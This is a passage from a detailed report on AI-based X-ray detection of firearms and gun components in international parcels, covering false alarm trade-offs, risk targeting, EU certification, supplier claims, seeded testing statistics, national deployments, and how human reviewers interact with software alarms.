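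Agencies rarely state what cost they assign to a false alarm or a missed gun, probably partly because they would have to put a value on a gun reaching its buyer. Different people also bear the consequences, with much of the delay falling on the carrier and the addressee and the risk from a missed gun falling on the public. A published threshold might also help smugglers. The National Academies report gives a rough cost for false alarms but none for a missed bomb, though it says the Transportation Security Administration prioritized detection and accepted many false alarms as a result.

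Elkan notes that the consequences of decisions need not be measured in money, so an agency could state how many needless openings it would accept to find one more gun. Without that figure, staff numbers probably determine the threshold. If reviewers can handle 5,000 alarms per million parcels, the software has to run at a false alarm rate of about 0.5%, regardless of how many guns it then misses.

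### Selecting parcels by risk first

Customs can also raise precision by changing which parcels the software searches. Agencies use the sender, the route, the declared contents and earlier seizures to pick out parcels that are more likely to hold contraband. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhancing drug detection in international mail with predictive AI* reports that the Australian government has introduced HERMES, a model that marks high-risk mail for drug checks, and that the country receives over 3 million international mail consignments a month. In the design of PARSEC, the EU parcel project, a targeting system guides which parcels to check, which threats to look for and where in the parcel to look.

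Choosing which parcels to screen can be fairly simple. The Australian National Audit Office's *Screening of International Mail* (2014) describes how the country's quarantine service sorted mail into cohorts, such as parcels from the United Kingdom, and assessed how much screening was worthwhile for each.

Suppose a risk model selects 5% of the million parcels, and these 50,000 contain six of the ten targets. That is 12 targets per 100,000 parcels, twelve times the average. At the Durham rates, the software would raise about 990 false alarms and 4.7 correct ones, so about one alarm in 210 would be correct instead of one in 2,500.

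But the other 950,000 parcels, which the software never checks, contain four targets. The overall detection rate is therefore 60% × 77.76%, or about 47%, even though the software's performance has not changed. An agency that reports only the detection rate among selected parcels would leave out most of its misses.

The gain also depends on how good the selection is. If the selected 5% contained only 5% of the targets, precision would not improve. The Canada Border Services Agency's *Audit of postal operations* notes that senders can give false information on a customs declaration and that recipients can use a post office box. Smugglers have more reason than most to do both. The audit also criticised the agency for monitoring its postal programme too little and recommended a framework for assessing how well the operations work. In Britain, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's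 *An inspection of Border Force's fast parcels operations* found very little technology in use in 2023 and predicted that better intelligence would eventually make targeting more accurate.

Results from opened parcels can improve a risk model, and PARSEC's design feeds them back for this purpose. But officers mostly open parcels that the model or the software has flagged. If the model rates a route as safe, officers open few parcels from it and find few guns, so the rating appears correct. Opening some randomly chosen parcels as well would counteract this bias, although guns are too rare for a small sample to reveal many.

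Risk rules can also spread false alarms unevenly. Pollanen gives an example of two neighbourhoods of equal size, where a system checks 100 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least three. An innocent person matches each indicator with a probability of 0.5% in one neighbourhood and 2% in the other. This fourfold difference gives the second neighbourhood about 23 times as many false alarms. Parcels from a country whose ordinary trade matches many risk indicators could similarly be delayed and opened far more often.

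An agency could apply a stricter threshold to the remaining parcels instead of leaving them unsearched. This follows from Elkan's rule, because the same image is less likely to show a firearm or component when the parcel is low-risk. In the table, the stricter threshold has a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 50%, which is an invented figure.

| What the software searches | Alarms | Targets flagged, of 10 | Correct alarms |
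|---|---|---|---|
| Every parcel, at one threshold | 19,808 | 7.8 | 1 in 2,547 |
| Only the selected 5% | 995 | 4.7 | 1 in 213 |
| Every parcel, with a stricter threshold for the other 95% | 1,947 | 6.7 | 1 in 292 |

Using two thresholds would find two more targets than searching only the selected parcels, but it would raise about 950 more alarms. It would also require X-raying every parcel, which Incheon already does for express shipments but many postal services do not.

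These figures assume that the software has the same error rates on selected and unselected parcels, which may be too optimistic. A risk model might select more parcels declared as car parts or tools because smugglers have used those descriptions before, and such parcels contain many metal shapes that set off false alarms. If the false alarm rate among the selected 50,000 were 4% instead of 1.98%, only about one alarm in 430 would be correct.

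## How systems are tested and what pilots and deployments report

The error rates in these calculations came from university studies, and a customs service cannot assume that a product it buys will do as well on its own scanners. It could rely on an official certificate, the supplier's figures or other countries' experience, or run its own test.

### The European airport certificate

Europe has an official test for APIDS, but only for airport checkpoints. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) has allowed airports to use the software on cabin baggage and staff belongings since April 2023. It must run with an explosives detection system, a scanner that raises its own alarms for explosives. On ordinary X-ray equipment, a screener must still view every image. On an explosives detection system, the software may analyse the image instead, and the screener deals only with the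 alarms. The test is important because, under this arrangement, a screener might never see an image in which the software missed a gun.

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental organisation, runs the testing programme. According to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*, laboratories in its member states measure each product against common standards. A product that passes automatically qualifies for the "EU Stamp", which new screening software generally needs before an airport can install it. ECAC's *CEP implements testing of APIDS and EVD* (2023) names five laboratories for testing APIDS: two in Germany and one each in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and France.

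A system that passes the test still needs approval from each country's aviation authority, which decides what its airports may use and can ask for more than the common standard. The German Federal Police Technology Centre did so when it certified software from the scanner maker Smiths Detection, Airport Technology reports.

Few products have passed so far. ECAC's public list, updated on 28 July 2026, includes two suppliers, both at Standard 1, one of three standards in the EU rules (ECAC, 2026). SeeTrue, a software company, obtained a Dutch national certificate in April 2025 (SeeTrue AI, 2026) and joined the ECAC list in January 2026, almost three years after ECAC chose the laboratories. Smiths Detection followed in April 2026. Bielby (2026) reports that its approval covers alarm-only viewing, in which reviewers see only the images that the software has flagged.

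Each entry on the list gives the scanner model, the detection software version and even the part numbers of the plastic trays that carry the bags. ECAC states that a result is valid only for the listed configuration, though its management group can accept a change if it judges that detection is unaffected, as it did for Smiths Detection in May 2026. All the listed scanners are CT machines for cabin baggage. A parcel belt with a different scanner, no trays and much more varied contents is far outside what the laboratories tested.

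The list contains no detection rates or false alarm rates. The requirements behind the three standards are in a separate Commission decision, and the Commission treats its sensitive parts as classified. Europalov's *Sikkerhet i sivil luftfart* (2025), a Norwegian page on EU legislation, notes that the Commission also withheld its December 2025 draft amendments to that decision. There is good reason for this secrecy, since smugglers could use a published list of test items and pass marks to learn what the software is allowed to miss.

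Secrecy also makes the certificate much less useful to a parcel service. Outsiders cannot tell whether the test includes loose firearm components, how many targets a product has to find, or how many false alarms it may raise. Two products that pass may differ widely. ECAC publishes only the passes, so a product missing from the list may have failed or may never have been entered. The programme gives its member states information on how equipment performs, so a customs service in one of those states may be able to learn more from its aviation authority than from the public list.

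The public EU rules contain no equivalent certificate for parcels. The 2023 regulation defines APIDS as software that finds prohibited items in "baggage or other consignments", which could include mail. But its list of screening methods that a carrier can record for air cargo and mail includes hand searches, X-ray equipment, dogs and several others, but not APIDS. A carrier could presumably record it only under "any other method". A draft amendment, the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2025), would extend the classified decision to cargo and mail, so future requirements for such software might not be public either. These rules exist to protect aircraft and do not set a standard for customs officers who search for guns after the parcel has landed.

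### What suppliers disclosed

A buyer of a parcel-screening system starts with the supplier's own figures. The most systematic public collection of such figures is the *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), a survey by the Swiss research centre CASRA for Switzerland's civil aviation office. CASRA contacted 16 companies and covered ten, all with products for airport checkpoints. For Rapiscan and Smiths Detection, it had to reuse answers from its first survey in 2021.

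CASRA summarises the detection rates as above 80%, and often above 90%, for almost all types of item, with guns slightly easier than knives. False alarm rates ranged from almost 0% to 10% and averaged less than 5%. Much less detail is public for individual companies:

| Supplier | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuctech | 85% to 98% for all objects | Under 5% |
| Rapiscan | Guns and blunt objects at least 90%, grenades at least 85%, knives at least 80% | Under 10% |
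| Smiths Detection | "High and at least comparable to human operators" | Under 10% |
| The other seven | No public figure | No public figure |

Only two of the ten suppliers gave a detection rate as a number. Others may have given theirs in confidence, since CASRA also wrote a restricted version for regulators and project members.

CASRA warns against comparing the rates because the suppliers did not test on the same set of items. One company may have used large pistols in half-empty bags and another small pistols among electronics. Some suppliers tested on thousands of scans of real bags, while others mixed in merged images. The suppliers give even less information about gun parts. Six list parts of handguns and rifles among the items they can detect, but of these only Nuctech has a public detection rate, which is given as a range for all objects together.

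Merged images are a problem in testing as well as in training. CASRA notes that merging can leave artefacts, and that software trained on merged images might learn to detect these instead of the weapons. If the supplier then tests that software on images merged in the same way, it will score highly by detecting the artefacts.

Some of the suppliers run an acceptance test with prohibited items after installing the software at a site, while others were confident enough in the software to skip this. All of them keep the software fixed during operation, partly because a system that learned from daily traffic might learn never to raise an alarm, as almost every bag is harmless. They release improvements as new versions, which need recertification where certification applies. A test result therefore stays valid until the next update, but a figure from 2023 probably describes software that the supplier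 has since replaced.

Every supplier told CASRA that its product would also suit other industries, and many customs services will hear the same claim. CASRA's survey includes no results from parcels to support it.

### The 2026 assessment for the EU

Three years later, in February 2026, Tech4Tracing, an organisation that develops software for recognising weapons, published *From Data to Detection*, a study of AI weapons detection in luggage and fast parcels, as part of an EU-funded project. *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026), the EU Global Threats programme's summary of the findings, reports that many suppliers make great claims for their products, but outsiders have struggled to verify them.

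The study attributes much of the technical difficulty to a lack of training data, especially for firearm components. Makers of illegal weapons are also using more carbon-infused polymers and aluminium, which look different from steel in an X-ray image. A detector that did well in a test on older steel pistols could therefore do worse on the guns in today's parcels. The study recommends that firearms trafficking experts help keep the algorithms and certification tests up to date.

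Its main proposal is for the EU to build a shared library of X-ray images and other sensor data, instead of paying for a separate collection in each project. Developers would train their software on it, and testers would use it to compare products. Tech4Tracing works in this field and could benefit from such a library, but such data is scarce.

The same image library can be used to develop and test a detector only if its managers withhold part of it from the developers. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) advises developers never to use test data to choose settings or designs, because the final score will then be too optimistic. It recommends keeping the test data hidden until every development decision is final, and preferably having more than one test set. For a firearms library, this means that the guns in the test images should not appear in any image used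 for development.

### How to run a seeded test

A customs service does not have to wait for a library or a certificate. It can run its own seeded test, with known targets hidden in the real stream of parcels. A sound test would go roughly as follows:

1. The service decides in advance what counts as a target and as a detection. If a parcel holds a gun part and a spanner, and the software marks only the spanner, officers may still open the parcel and find the part. Counted by parcel, that is a detection. Counted by item, it is a miss.
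2. The supplier fixes the software version and the threshold, and changes neither until the test is over.
3. The service collects inert guns and components that the supplier has never scanned. Recent seizures and advice from firearms specialists determine the mix.
4. People who do not work for the supplier pack the targets among ordinary goods, with the variety of contents and packaging found in real mail.
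5. A small team feeds the parcels in at irregular times, on every type of scanner in use, without telling the reviewers. The team tracks each parcel and removes it before it can leave the building.
6. The team records separately whether the software raised an alarm, whether the reviewer sent the parcel for opening, and whether the officer who opened it found the target.
7. It also counts the alarms on ordinary parcels in the same period.

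The sixth step is to record the software's errors separately from the staff's. If the software flags 95% of the targets and reviewers dismiss 10% of those alarms, about 86% of the targets reach an officer who opens the box. An agency that records only the final result cannot tell whether to retrain the software or the reviewers.

The seventh step gives a false alarm rate at the same threshold as the detection rate. This part of the test is easy because harmless parcels are plentiful. Guns are so rare in the mail that the team can treat nearly every alarm on an ordinary parcel as false, unless the search finds a gun.

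Threat image projection, or merging images, can supply many more trials than physical parcels. However, it does not test the scanner, and it may leave the artefacts CASRA describes. A service could use merged images for frequent checks and physical parcels for the main measurement.

### How many targets a test needs

A small test can give a high detection rate by luck. If the software finds x of n targets, the observed rate is p = x/n, and a common way to express the uncertainty is the *Wilson interval*:

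(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, this gives a 95% interval. If the test were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The table shows the intervals for tests of different sizes in which the software finds about 97% of the targets.

| Targets found | 95% interval for the true detection rate |
|---|---|
| 29 of 30 | 83.3% to 99.4% |
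| 97 of 100 | 91.5% to 99.0% |
| 291 of 300 | 94.4% to 98.4% |
| 970 of 1,000 | 95.7% to 97.9% |

After a test with 100 targets, the software's true miss rate for guns could be anywhere from 1% to more than 8%. A test with 1,000 targets narrows this range to about 2% to 4%. At 20 seeded parcels a day, the larger test would take 50 working days, which is far less work than opening millions of parcels at random.

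The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the 100 parcels contain only ten different guns, each packed ten times. If the software fails to recognise one of them, it will probably miss that gun repeatedly. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of times the team uses each gun and ρ measures how similar the results for the same gun are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 10 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 100 parcels provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. The interval around 97% then runs from about 78% to nearly 100%. Adding more guns improves a test more than repacking the same ones, and a supplier who reports thousands of test images should also report how many weapons they show.

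An overall detection rate can also hide poor detection of one category. Suppose the software finds 895 of 900 complete guns and common parts, but only 75 of 100 conversion devices. Its overall rate is 97% (970 of 1,000 targets), yet it misses a quarter of the conversion devices. A service that cares about a particular component needs to test enough examples, probably at least 100, to measure a separate rate for it.

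Comparing two products takes even more targets. If their true detection rates are 95% and 97%, a test would need about 1,500 targets per product to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Running the same parcels through both systems usually reduces that number, because the guns and clutter are then the same for both.

The false alarm rate is easier to measure precisely. If the software flags 200 of 10,000 ordinary parcels, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.7% to 2.3%. The main risk is testing in an unusual week, so it makes sense to include a busy season.

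### The CEASEFIRE customs pilot

The public result closest to such a test comes from a parcel tool that the computer vision group at Harokopio University of Athens developed for the EU-funded CEASEFIRE project. Papadopoulos, in *Innovation alert*, reports that the tool achieved over 97% "correct detection performance" in pilot studies on fast parcels at customs services, under real operating conditions.

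The announcement does not define "correct detection" or give the number of targets, and the figure could mean at least three things. If it is a detection rate, the software missed up to 3% of the targets. If it is precision, up to 3% of the alarms were false. In ordinary mail with one target in 100,000 parcels, that would require a false alarm rate of about one in three million, so a precision of 97% would be plausible only if the team had added many targets. If the figure is accuracy, it is hard to interpret without the proportion of targets.

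The announcement gives a single figure for guns, parts and ammunition together, which seems most naturally read as a detection rate. It gives no false alarm rate. The developers reported the result themselves while exploring commercial uses for the tool. The result may still be correct, but a customs service would want the underlying counts before relying on it.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers April 2024 to September 2025, describes the project's pilot demonstrations as planned and under way, and gives no detection figures. The project was aiming for a technology close to market, so the pilots may have served more to demonstrate the technology than to measure its performance.

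### China Customs

China has by far the largest deployment for which figures are public. In WCO News' *Automating image analysis* (2024), China Customs describes software on hundreds of its scanners, including CT machines for luggage, mail and packages. The software looks for nearly 100 kinds of prohibited items, including firearms and ammunition, and can also recognise more than 2,000 types of ordinary goods. Its alarms have led customs to more than 20,000 smuggling attempts since 2022.

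The 20,000 smuggling attempts work out to about 22 a day up to the article's publication in June 2024, which shows that the software is in serious use and that officers act on its alarms. But the total covers every kind of contraband, from drugs to ivory, and every kind of scanner, including those for trucks and trains. China Customs does not report how many of the attempts involved firearms, how many came by parcel, how many other attempts the software missed, or how many alarms officers had to check to find the 20,000.

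According to the account, the agency first deployed any algorithm with an accuracy above 95% at all its sites. This caused two problems. Goods with the same tariff code can look very different, so an algorithm that worked at one port could fail at another, and running many algorithms on the same image raised the false alarm rate. The agency then let its regional districts choose algorithms according to their own risks, but kept a national set for goods that matter everywhere. When an algorithm causes too many false alarms, headquarters withdraws it, analyses the causes, and has it retested after an update.

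After this change, accuracy on CT scanners rose by nearly 6% and the false alarm rate fell by nearly 5%. On large scanners for vehicles and containers, accuracy rose by about 5% and the false alarm rate fell by about 8%. It is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative changes. If the false alarm rate had been 10%, a fall of 5 percentage points would bring it to 5%, but a relative fall of 5% would bring it to 9.5%.

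Some of the improvement may also come from searching for fewer types of goods. A withdrawn algorithm raises no false alarms, and the agency probably does not count the goods it would have found as misses. Withdrawing an algorithm is sensible for a type of fruit that never passes through a given port, but it would be a poor way to improve the figures for gun parts, which a district may rarely see because nobody there is finding them. The agency's original design applied the algorithms for firearms and other prohibited items to every image, but the agency does not explain whether districts can now switch them off.

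The World Customs Organization's *Case study on the adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* is based on a visit to China in late 2024. The CT software can detect guns and their parts, and for express and postal parcels it also compares the scan with the declared name, quantity and weight. On vehicle scans and CT scans of express parcels, the software is reportedly as accurate as an officer with two to three years of experience. Some sites now need 57% fewer staff.

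Neither claim is detailed enough to judge. The case study does not describe how the comparison with officers was made, and an officer with two or three years of experience may be good at recognising undeclared watches and still miss most gun parts. The 57% figure applies only to some sites and does not show whether those sites find as much as before. The case study repeats the changes in accuracy and false alarms reported earlier, but this is not independent confirmation, because China Customs funded the wider project and supplied the information.

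Few other customs services have comparable experience. In a World Customs Organization survey from July 2024, only 12 member administrations had adopted AI or machine learning for any purpose, while 88 were developing or considering it.

### SF Express

SF Express, a Chinese courier, screens parcels together with the State Post Bureau, the national postal regulator. *End-to-end intelligence*, an article from the Universal Postal Union, describes more than 1,000 high-speed X-ray machines at over 100 sorting sites. Software examines each image first and passes suspicious ones to a person. According to the article, this cuts the staff needed by 80% and the error rate by 25%.

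The scale shows that software can screen every parcel without holding up the sorting line. The labour figure is weak evidence of how well the software detects firearms, because staff needs fall whenever people look at fewer images, even if the software picks the wrong ones.

The error figure is harder to interpret because the article does not define an error. Suppose screeners made 40 misses and 360 false alarms, or 400 errors in total. If the new system makes 60 misses and 240 false alarms, it makes 25% fewer errors but misses 50% more targets. The real change may be much better, but a combined error rate cannot rule out a rise in misses. The article gives no result for firearms, which are only one of the hazards that a courier looks for.

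### Japan and Korea

Japan has instead tried to recognise harmless mail and leave the rest to officers. Japan Customs' *AI を活用した X線画像の認識・識別に関する調査研究* evaluates research into AI for X-ray images from fiscal year 2017 to 2020. The customs laboratory trained software on 21 categories of goods and raised recall to at least 90% for each. It later reduced the categories to ten and improved the recognition of paper, which makes up a particularly large share of inspected items. In a trial with a real conveyor and sorting machine, the system separated "low-risk items" from everything else.

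Here, unlike in a gun detector, a recall of 90% means that the software recognises 90% of the parcels of paper. Officers may have to inspect the other 10% unnecessarily. The dangerous error is to classify a parcel with a gun part as low-risk, and the evaluation does not report how often this would happen. Measuring it would take a seeded test, with gun parts hidden in the kinds of goods that the system treats as low-risk.

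The approach could still suit mail well, because a parcel of documents has a fairly simple image that software may be able to clear reliably, while a parcel of tools could always go to a person. Japan Customs' *密輸防止に向けた税関の取り組み*, a 2025 overview of its work against smuggling, states that the agency now makes partial use of AI to select international mail for inspection. The agency is also studying automatic detection with CT, but for drugs. The overview gives no error rates for the system in use.

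South Korea's recent work also focuses on drugs. Maeil Business Newspaper's *AI screening and detection set for full use at ports, airports* (2024) describes a new X-ray scanner for small cargo that measures scattered as well as transmitted rays, which helps reveal low-density substances. The government planned to finish testing it by the end of 2024. The article gives no accuracy figures, and a scanner designed to reveal powders may do little to distinguish a metal gun part from a machine part.

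### Which figures apply to guns in parcels

Most of the published numbers are about something other than how reliably software finds firearms in parcels:

| Source | Figure | From parcels? | Separate figure for firearms? | False alarm rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAC | Pass at Standard 1 | No, cabin baggage | Not public | Not public |
| CASRA (Rapiscan) | At least 90% of guns detected | No, checkpoint systems | Yes | Under 10% |
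| Papadopoulos (CEASEFIRE) | Over 97% "correct detection" | Yes | Yes, combined with parts and ammunition | No |
| WCO News (China Customs) | 20,000 smuggling attempts found | Partly | No | No |
| WCO News (China Customs, CT) | Accuracy up nearly 6% | Partly | No | Only the change |
| UPU (SF Express) | 80% less labour, 25% lower error rate | Yes | No | No |
| Japan Customs | Recall of at least 90% per category | Yes, mail | No | No |

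Only the CEASEFIRE figure is specific to guns, gun parts and ammunition in parcels. It is encouraging, but a service could not use it to choose a threshold or plan staffing unless the developers also released how many targets and different weapons the test included, how many ordinary parcels were scanned, and how many alarms each group produced. The Chinese and Japanese results are better evidence that software can work at the speed and scale of a sorting centre than that it can find guns.

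China Customs may already have more useful figures. It has to measure each algorithm's false alarms separately to decide which ones to withdraw, and it could probably do the same for its firearm algorithms on CT scans of parcels.

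## How reviewers and software work together

The number of guns a service finds depends on the software, the reviewer, and which of them examines the image first. Adding a reviewer can raise or lower that number.

### Four ways to divide the work

The arrangement that looks most cautious shows the reviewer every image, with a frame around anything the software has flagged. The reviewer checks the frames, searches the rest of the image and decides.

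A service can also show any alarm only after the reviewer has seen the plain image and recorded a decision. If the reviewer's decision and the software's result differ, the reviewer looks again or asks a colleague. This order prevents the alarm from influencing the first judgement, but each disagreement adds work.

In alarm-only viewing, the software examines every image, and parcels without an alarm continue to delivery. The reviewer sees only the flagged images and decides which of those parcels officers should open.

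With automatic diversion, the conveyor sends every flagged parcel straight to an officer who opens it, and no reviewer can cancel the alarm. Reviewers may still view the images the software did not flag.

| Arrangement | Who can correct a software miss? | Who can correct a false alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Every image, alarms marked | The reviewer | The reviewer |
| Reviewer decides first | The reviewer | The reviewer, at the second look |
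| Alarm-only viewing | Nobody | The reviewer |
| Automatic diversion | The reviewer, but only if someone views the unflagged images | The officer who opens the parcel |

### What two imperfect checks achieve together

Suppose the software flags 90% of parcels with a gun, and reviewers working without it would pick out 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the guns the software misses are no harder for reviewers than any others. If officers open a parcel only when both flag it, the detection rate is

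0.90 × 0.80 = 72%

If they open it when either flags it, a gun gets through only when both miss it, and the rate is

1 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 98%

Alarm-only viewing requires both the software and the reviewer to detect an item, so adding a reviewer lowers the detection rate from 90% to 72%, but also reduces needless openings. With automatic diversion, detection by either is enough, as long as reviewers also view the unflagged images. If nobody views them, the rate is the software's 90%. When reviewers see every image with the alarms marked, the result depends on how they treat the alarms. They could reach 98% by accepting every correct alarm and searching the rest of each image as well as they would have without the software. If they ignored the alarms, they would stay at 80%.

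The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If the software wrongly flags 2% of harmless parcels and reviewers wrongly flag 5%, officers will open 0.1% of harmless parcels if both must flag a parcel, and 6.9% if one flag is enough. For every million harmless parcels, that is 1,000 needless openings under the first rule and 69,000 under the second.

Errors are seldom independent, because clutter that hides a small part from the software also tends to hide it from a person. Let c be the covariance between the two results, which is positive when the software and the reviewer tend to find the same guns. Then

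both flag the gun = 72% + c

at least one flags it = 98% − c

For example, reviewers might spot 85% of the guns that the software flags but only 35% of those it misses. They still spot 80% overall, but c is now 4.5 percentage points. Of all the guns, 76.5% are flagged by both and 93.5% by at least one. Dependence makes alarm-only viewing look slightly better and a reviewer's search of unflagged images much worse.

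Real decisions make it possible to check for dependence. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, collected 33,819 images of bags from airport checkpoints, with the decisions that more than 100 inspectors had made on them. They then ran a detector on the same images and asked an expert to judge who had been right. The expert's judgements imply that 8,627 bags held a prohibited item:

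| | Detector flagged | Detector cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector flagged | 7,448 | 339 |
| Inspector cleared | 840 | None recorded |

The inspectors found 90.3% of the items and the detector found 96.1%. The detector alone found 840 items, the inspectors alone found 339, and both found 7,448. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 38 items (840 × 339 / 7,448). The study records no shared misses because it assumes that every bag both cleared was harmless. For the same reason, it reports a 100% detection rate for flagging a bag whenever either one does.

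The detector flagged 4,952 harmless bags and the inspectors flagged 1,224. Both flagged 479 of the same bags, twice the roughly 241 expected if their errors were independent. The inspectors decided without seeing the detector's alarms, so the extra overlap is probably due to the bags themselves.

Huang and colleagues also estimate that alarm-only viewing would cut viewing time by 60%, and their figures give it a detection rate of 96.1%. That rate assumes that inspectors would accept every correct alarm. They had cleared 840 of the bags with correct alarms when they first saw them, and if they did so again, the rate would be 86.3%. The result therefore depends on whether an alarm would have changed their minds, which the study could not determine. About four in five of the items were power banks, so the rates are weak evidence of how well guns would be detected.

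### Why reviewers miss rare guns

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this *low-prevalence effect* in 2005 with an artificial baggage search. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that trained US airport officers show the effect too.

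This is partly because people search less. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-tracking studies, reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects per image and decide sooner that there is nothing to find.

They also demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Psychologists separate this caution, the *criterion*, from *sensitivity*, the ability to tell targets from harmless objects. Sensitivity is

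d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the detection rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. A reviewer with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% has a d′ of about 2.5. If the same reviewer becomes more cautious, so that the false alarm rate falls to 1%, the detection rate drops to 56% while d′ stays the same. The reviewer is as skilled as before but misses more than twice as many guns.

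Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", while their sensitivity (the ability to tell targets from non-targets) did not change reliably. They also found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The average shift may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

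Most of the experiments made targets rare by putting them in 2% to 5% of images, and few went below 1%. Guns in the mail are probably far rarer. If one parcel in 100,000 contains a gun or component, a reviewer who views an image every ten seconds for eight hours a day will see one about every 35 working days. No experiment in the meta-analysis used targets that rare, but Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew as the gap in prevalence widened, so there is little reason to expect parcel reviewers to do better than the people in the experiments.

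### Why reviewers ignore correct alarms

A detector could compensate for this caution by showing reviewers where to look. But almost all of its alarms on mail are false, and reviewers who see many false alarms may begin to dismiss correct ones. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect*, or alarm fatigue.

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested the effect on 122 airport screeners in a simulated search of cabin bags. The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonator of a bomb and often look like a harmless organic mass. A simulated aid put red frames around possible explosives. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) describes its three versions:

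| Version of the aid | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correct alarms | Alarms that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like scanners then in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The share of alarms that screeners accepted was close to the share that were correct. They accepted correct alarms more often than false ones and dismissed most of the false ones. But when using the version with a 20% false alarm rate, they also ignored about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives. This happened much less with complete bombs, which they recognised well without help.

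Reviewers may handle alarms on loose gun components more like alarms on bare explosives than alarms on complete guns, because they often cannot confirm from the image that a small metal part belongs to a weapon. If a detector flagged 90% of such parts and reviewers dismissed half of those correct alarms, the remaining alarms would lead officers to only 45% of the parts. Correct alarms may also be much rarer in mail than in the experiment, perhaps one in thousands rather than at least three in ten.

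Detection seems to improve when screeners cannot dismiss alarms. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments with screeners from two international airports, who differed in experience and familiarity with automated aids. They compared screening with no aid, with alarms that screeners could dismiss, and with automatic diversion of every flagged bag. Automatic diversion gave the best detection, with slightly more false alarms. Screeners with less than a year in the job gained most from the aid. It helped experienced screeners only with bare explosives, because they already detected complete bombs well.

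### Over-reliance and misplaced alarms

Reviewers can also trust the software too much. They may accept an alarm without checking it, or take the absence of one as proof that a parcel is harmless. If an alarm marks the wrong part of a parcel, a reviewer who finds nothing there may stop searching.

A later experiment by the same first author, whose name also appears as Huegli, tested misplaced alarms. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from 99 of the 112 professional screeners recruited at one airport. Each viewed 534 images of cabin bags, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. A simulated decision aid flagged 48 of the bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms. For one group of screeners, all the wrong alarms fell on harmless bags. For another, they all fell on bags with a gun or knife, but in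 the wrong part of the image. A third group saw an equal mix.

Screeners who saw misplaced alarms missed more knives, by about 8 percentage points. The effect was smaller for guns, which are easier to recognise, although the group with mixed errors also found fewer of them than the group with ordinary false alarms. The screeners knew that an alarm might be misplaced and had practised with the aid beforehand. In a parcel, an alarm on a harmless tool could similarly distract a screener from a gun part, so marking the wrong object may be worse than marking nothing.

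The experiment also gives some reassurance about over-reliance. The aid missed a quarter of the bombs, yet the three groups found 90% to 93% of all bombs. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the aid missed. But they had 16 such bombs to find in a single session, which gave them good reason to keep searching, whereas a parcel reviewer may work for years without knowingly encountering a gun that the software missed.

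### The trials of 2025 and 2026

These experiments with airport screeners used aids that look for explosives. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested an aid for guns, knives, scissors and cutters in simulated subway bags. The 18 graduate students who took part were split into three groups of six, with aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. When the aid gave simple "danger" and "safe" messages, the students' d′ exceeded that of the software alone by about 70%, 41% and 11% respectively, so people added less as the software improved.

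More detailed messages did not always help. Two further messages, "warning" and "possible safe", marked cases where the software was less certain. With the best aid, students who saw all four messages had a d′ of 1.87, below the software's own 2.56. The groups were very small, so this result does not rule out graded alarms, but it is a reason to test them before use.

The students also tried alarm-only viewing. Those with the weakest aid considered it unacceptable, while those with the best aid rated it highest for trust. But even at 90% reliability, the software did not show them three of every 30 forbidden items. Zhou did not compare detection under alarm-only viewing with detection under the other arrangements, so the rating shows only that these students were willing to use it.

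Two larger efforts may provide more evidence. In June 2025, CASRA used eye tracking to study airport officers aided by software that marks guns and knives. It says it will report results after analysing the data (*Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis*, 2025). The Canadian Air Transport Security Authority (CATSA) is testing alarm-only viewing on CT scanners at its own facility and preparing an airport trial. It has also collected live data on a multi-view scanner at Toronto's main airport to measure detection and false alarms (*Beyond the Checkpoint*, 2026).

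None of this research used parcels:

| Study | Participants | Images | What the software looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hättenschwiler and colleagues, 2018 | Professional screeners at two airports | Cabin bags | Explosives |
| Hügli and colleagues, 2020 | 122 professional screeners | Cabin bags | Explosives |
| Huegli and colleagues, 2025 | 99 professional screeners | Cabin bags | Explosives |
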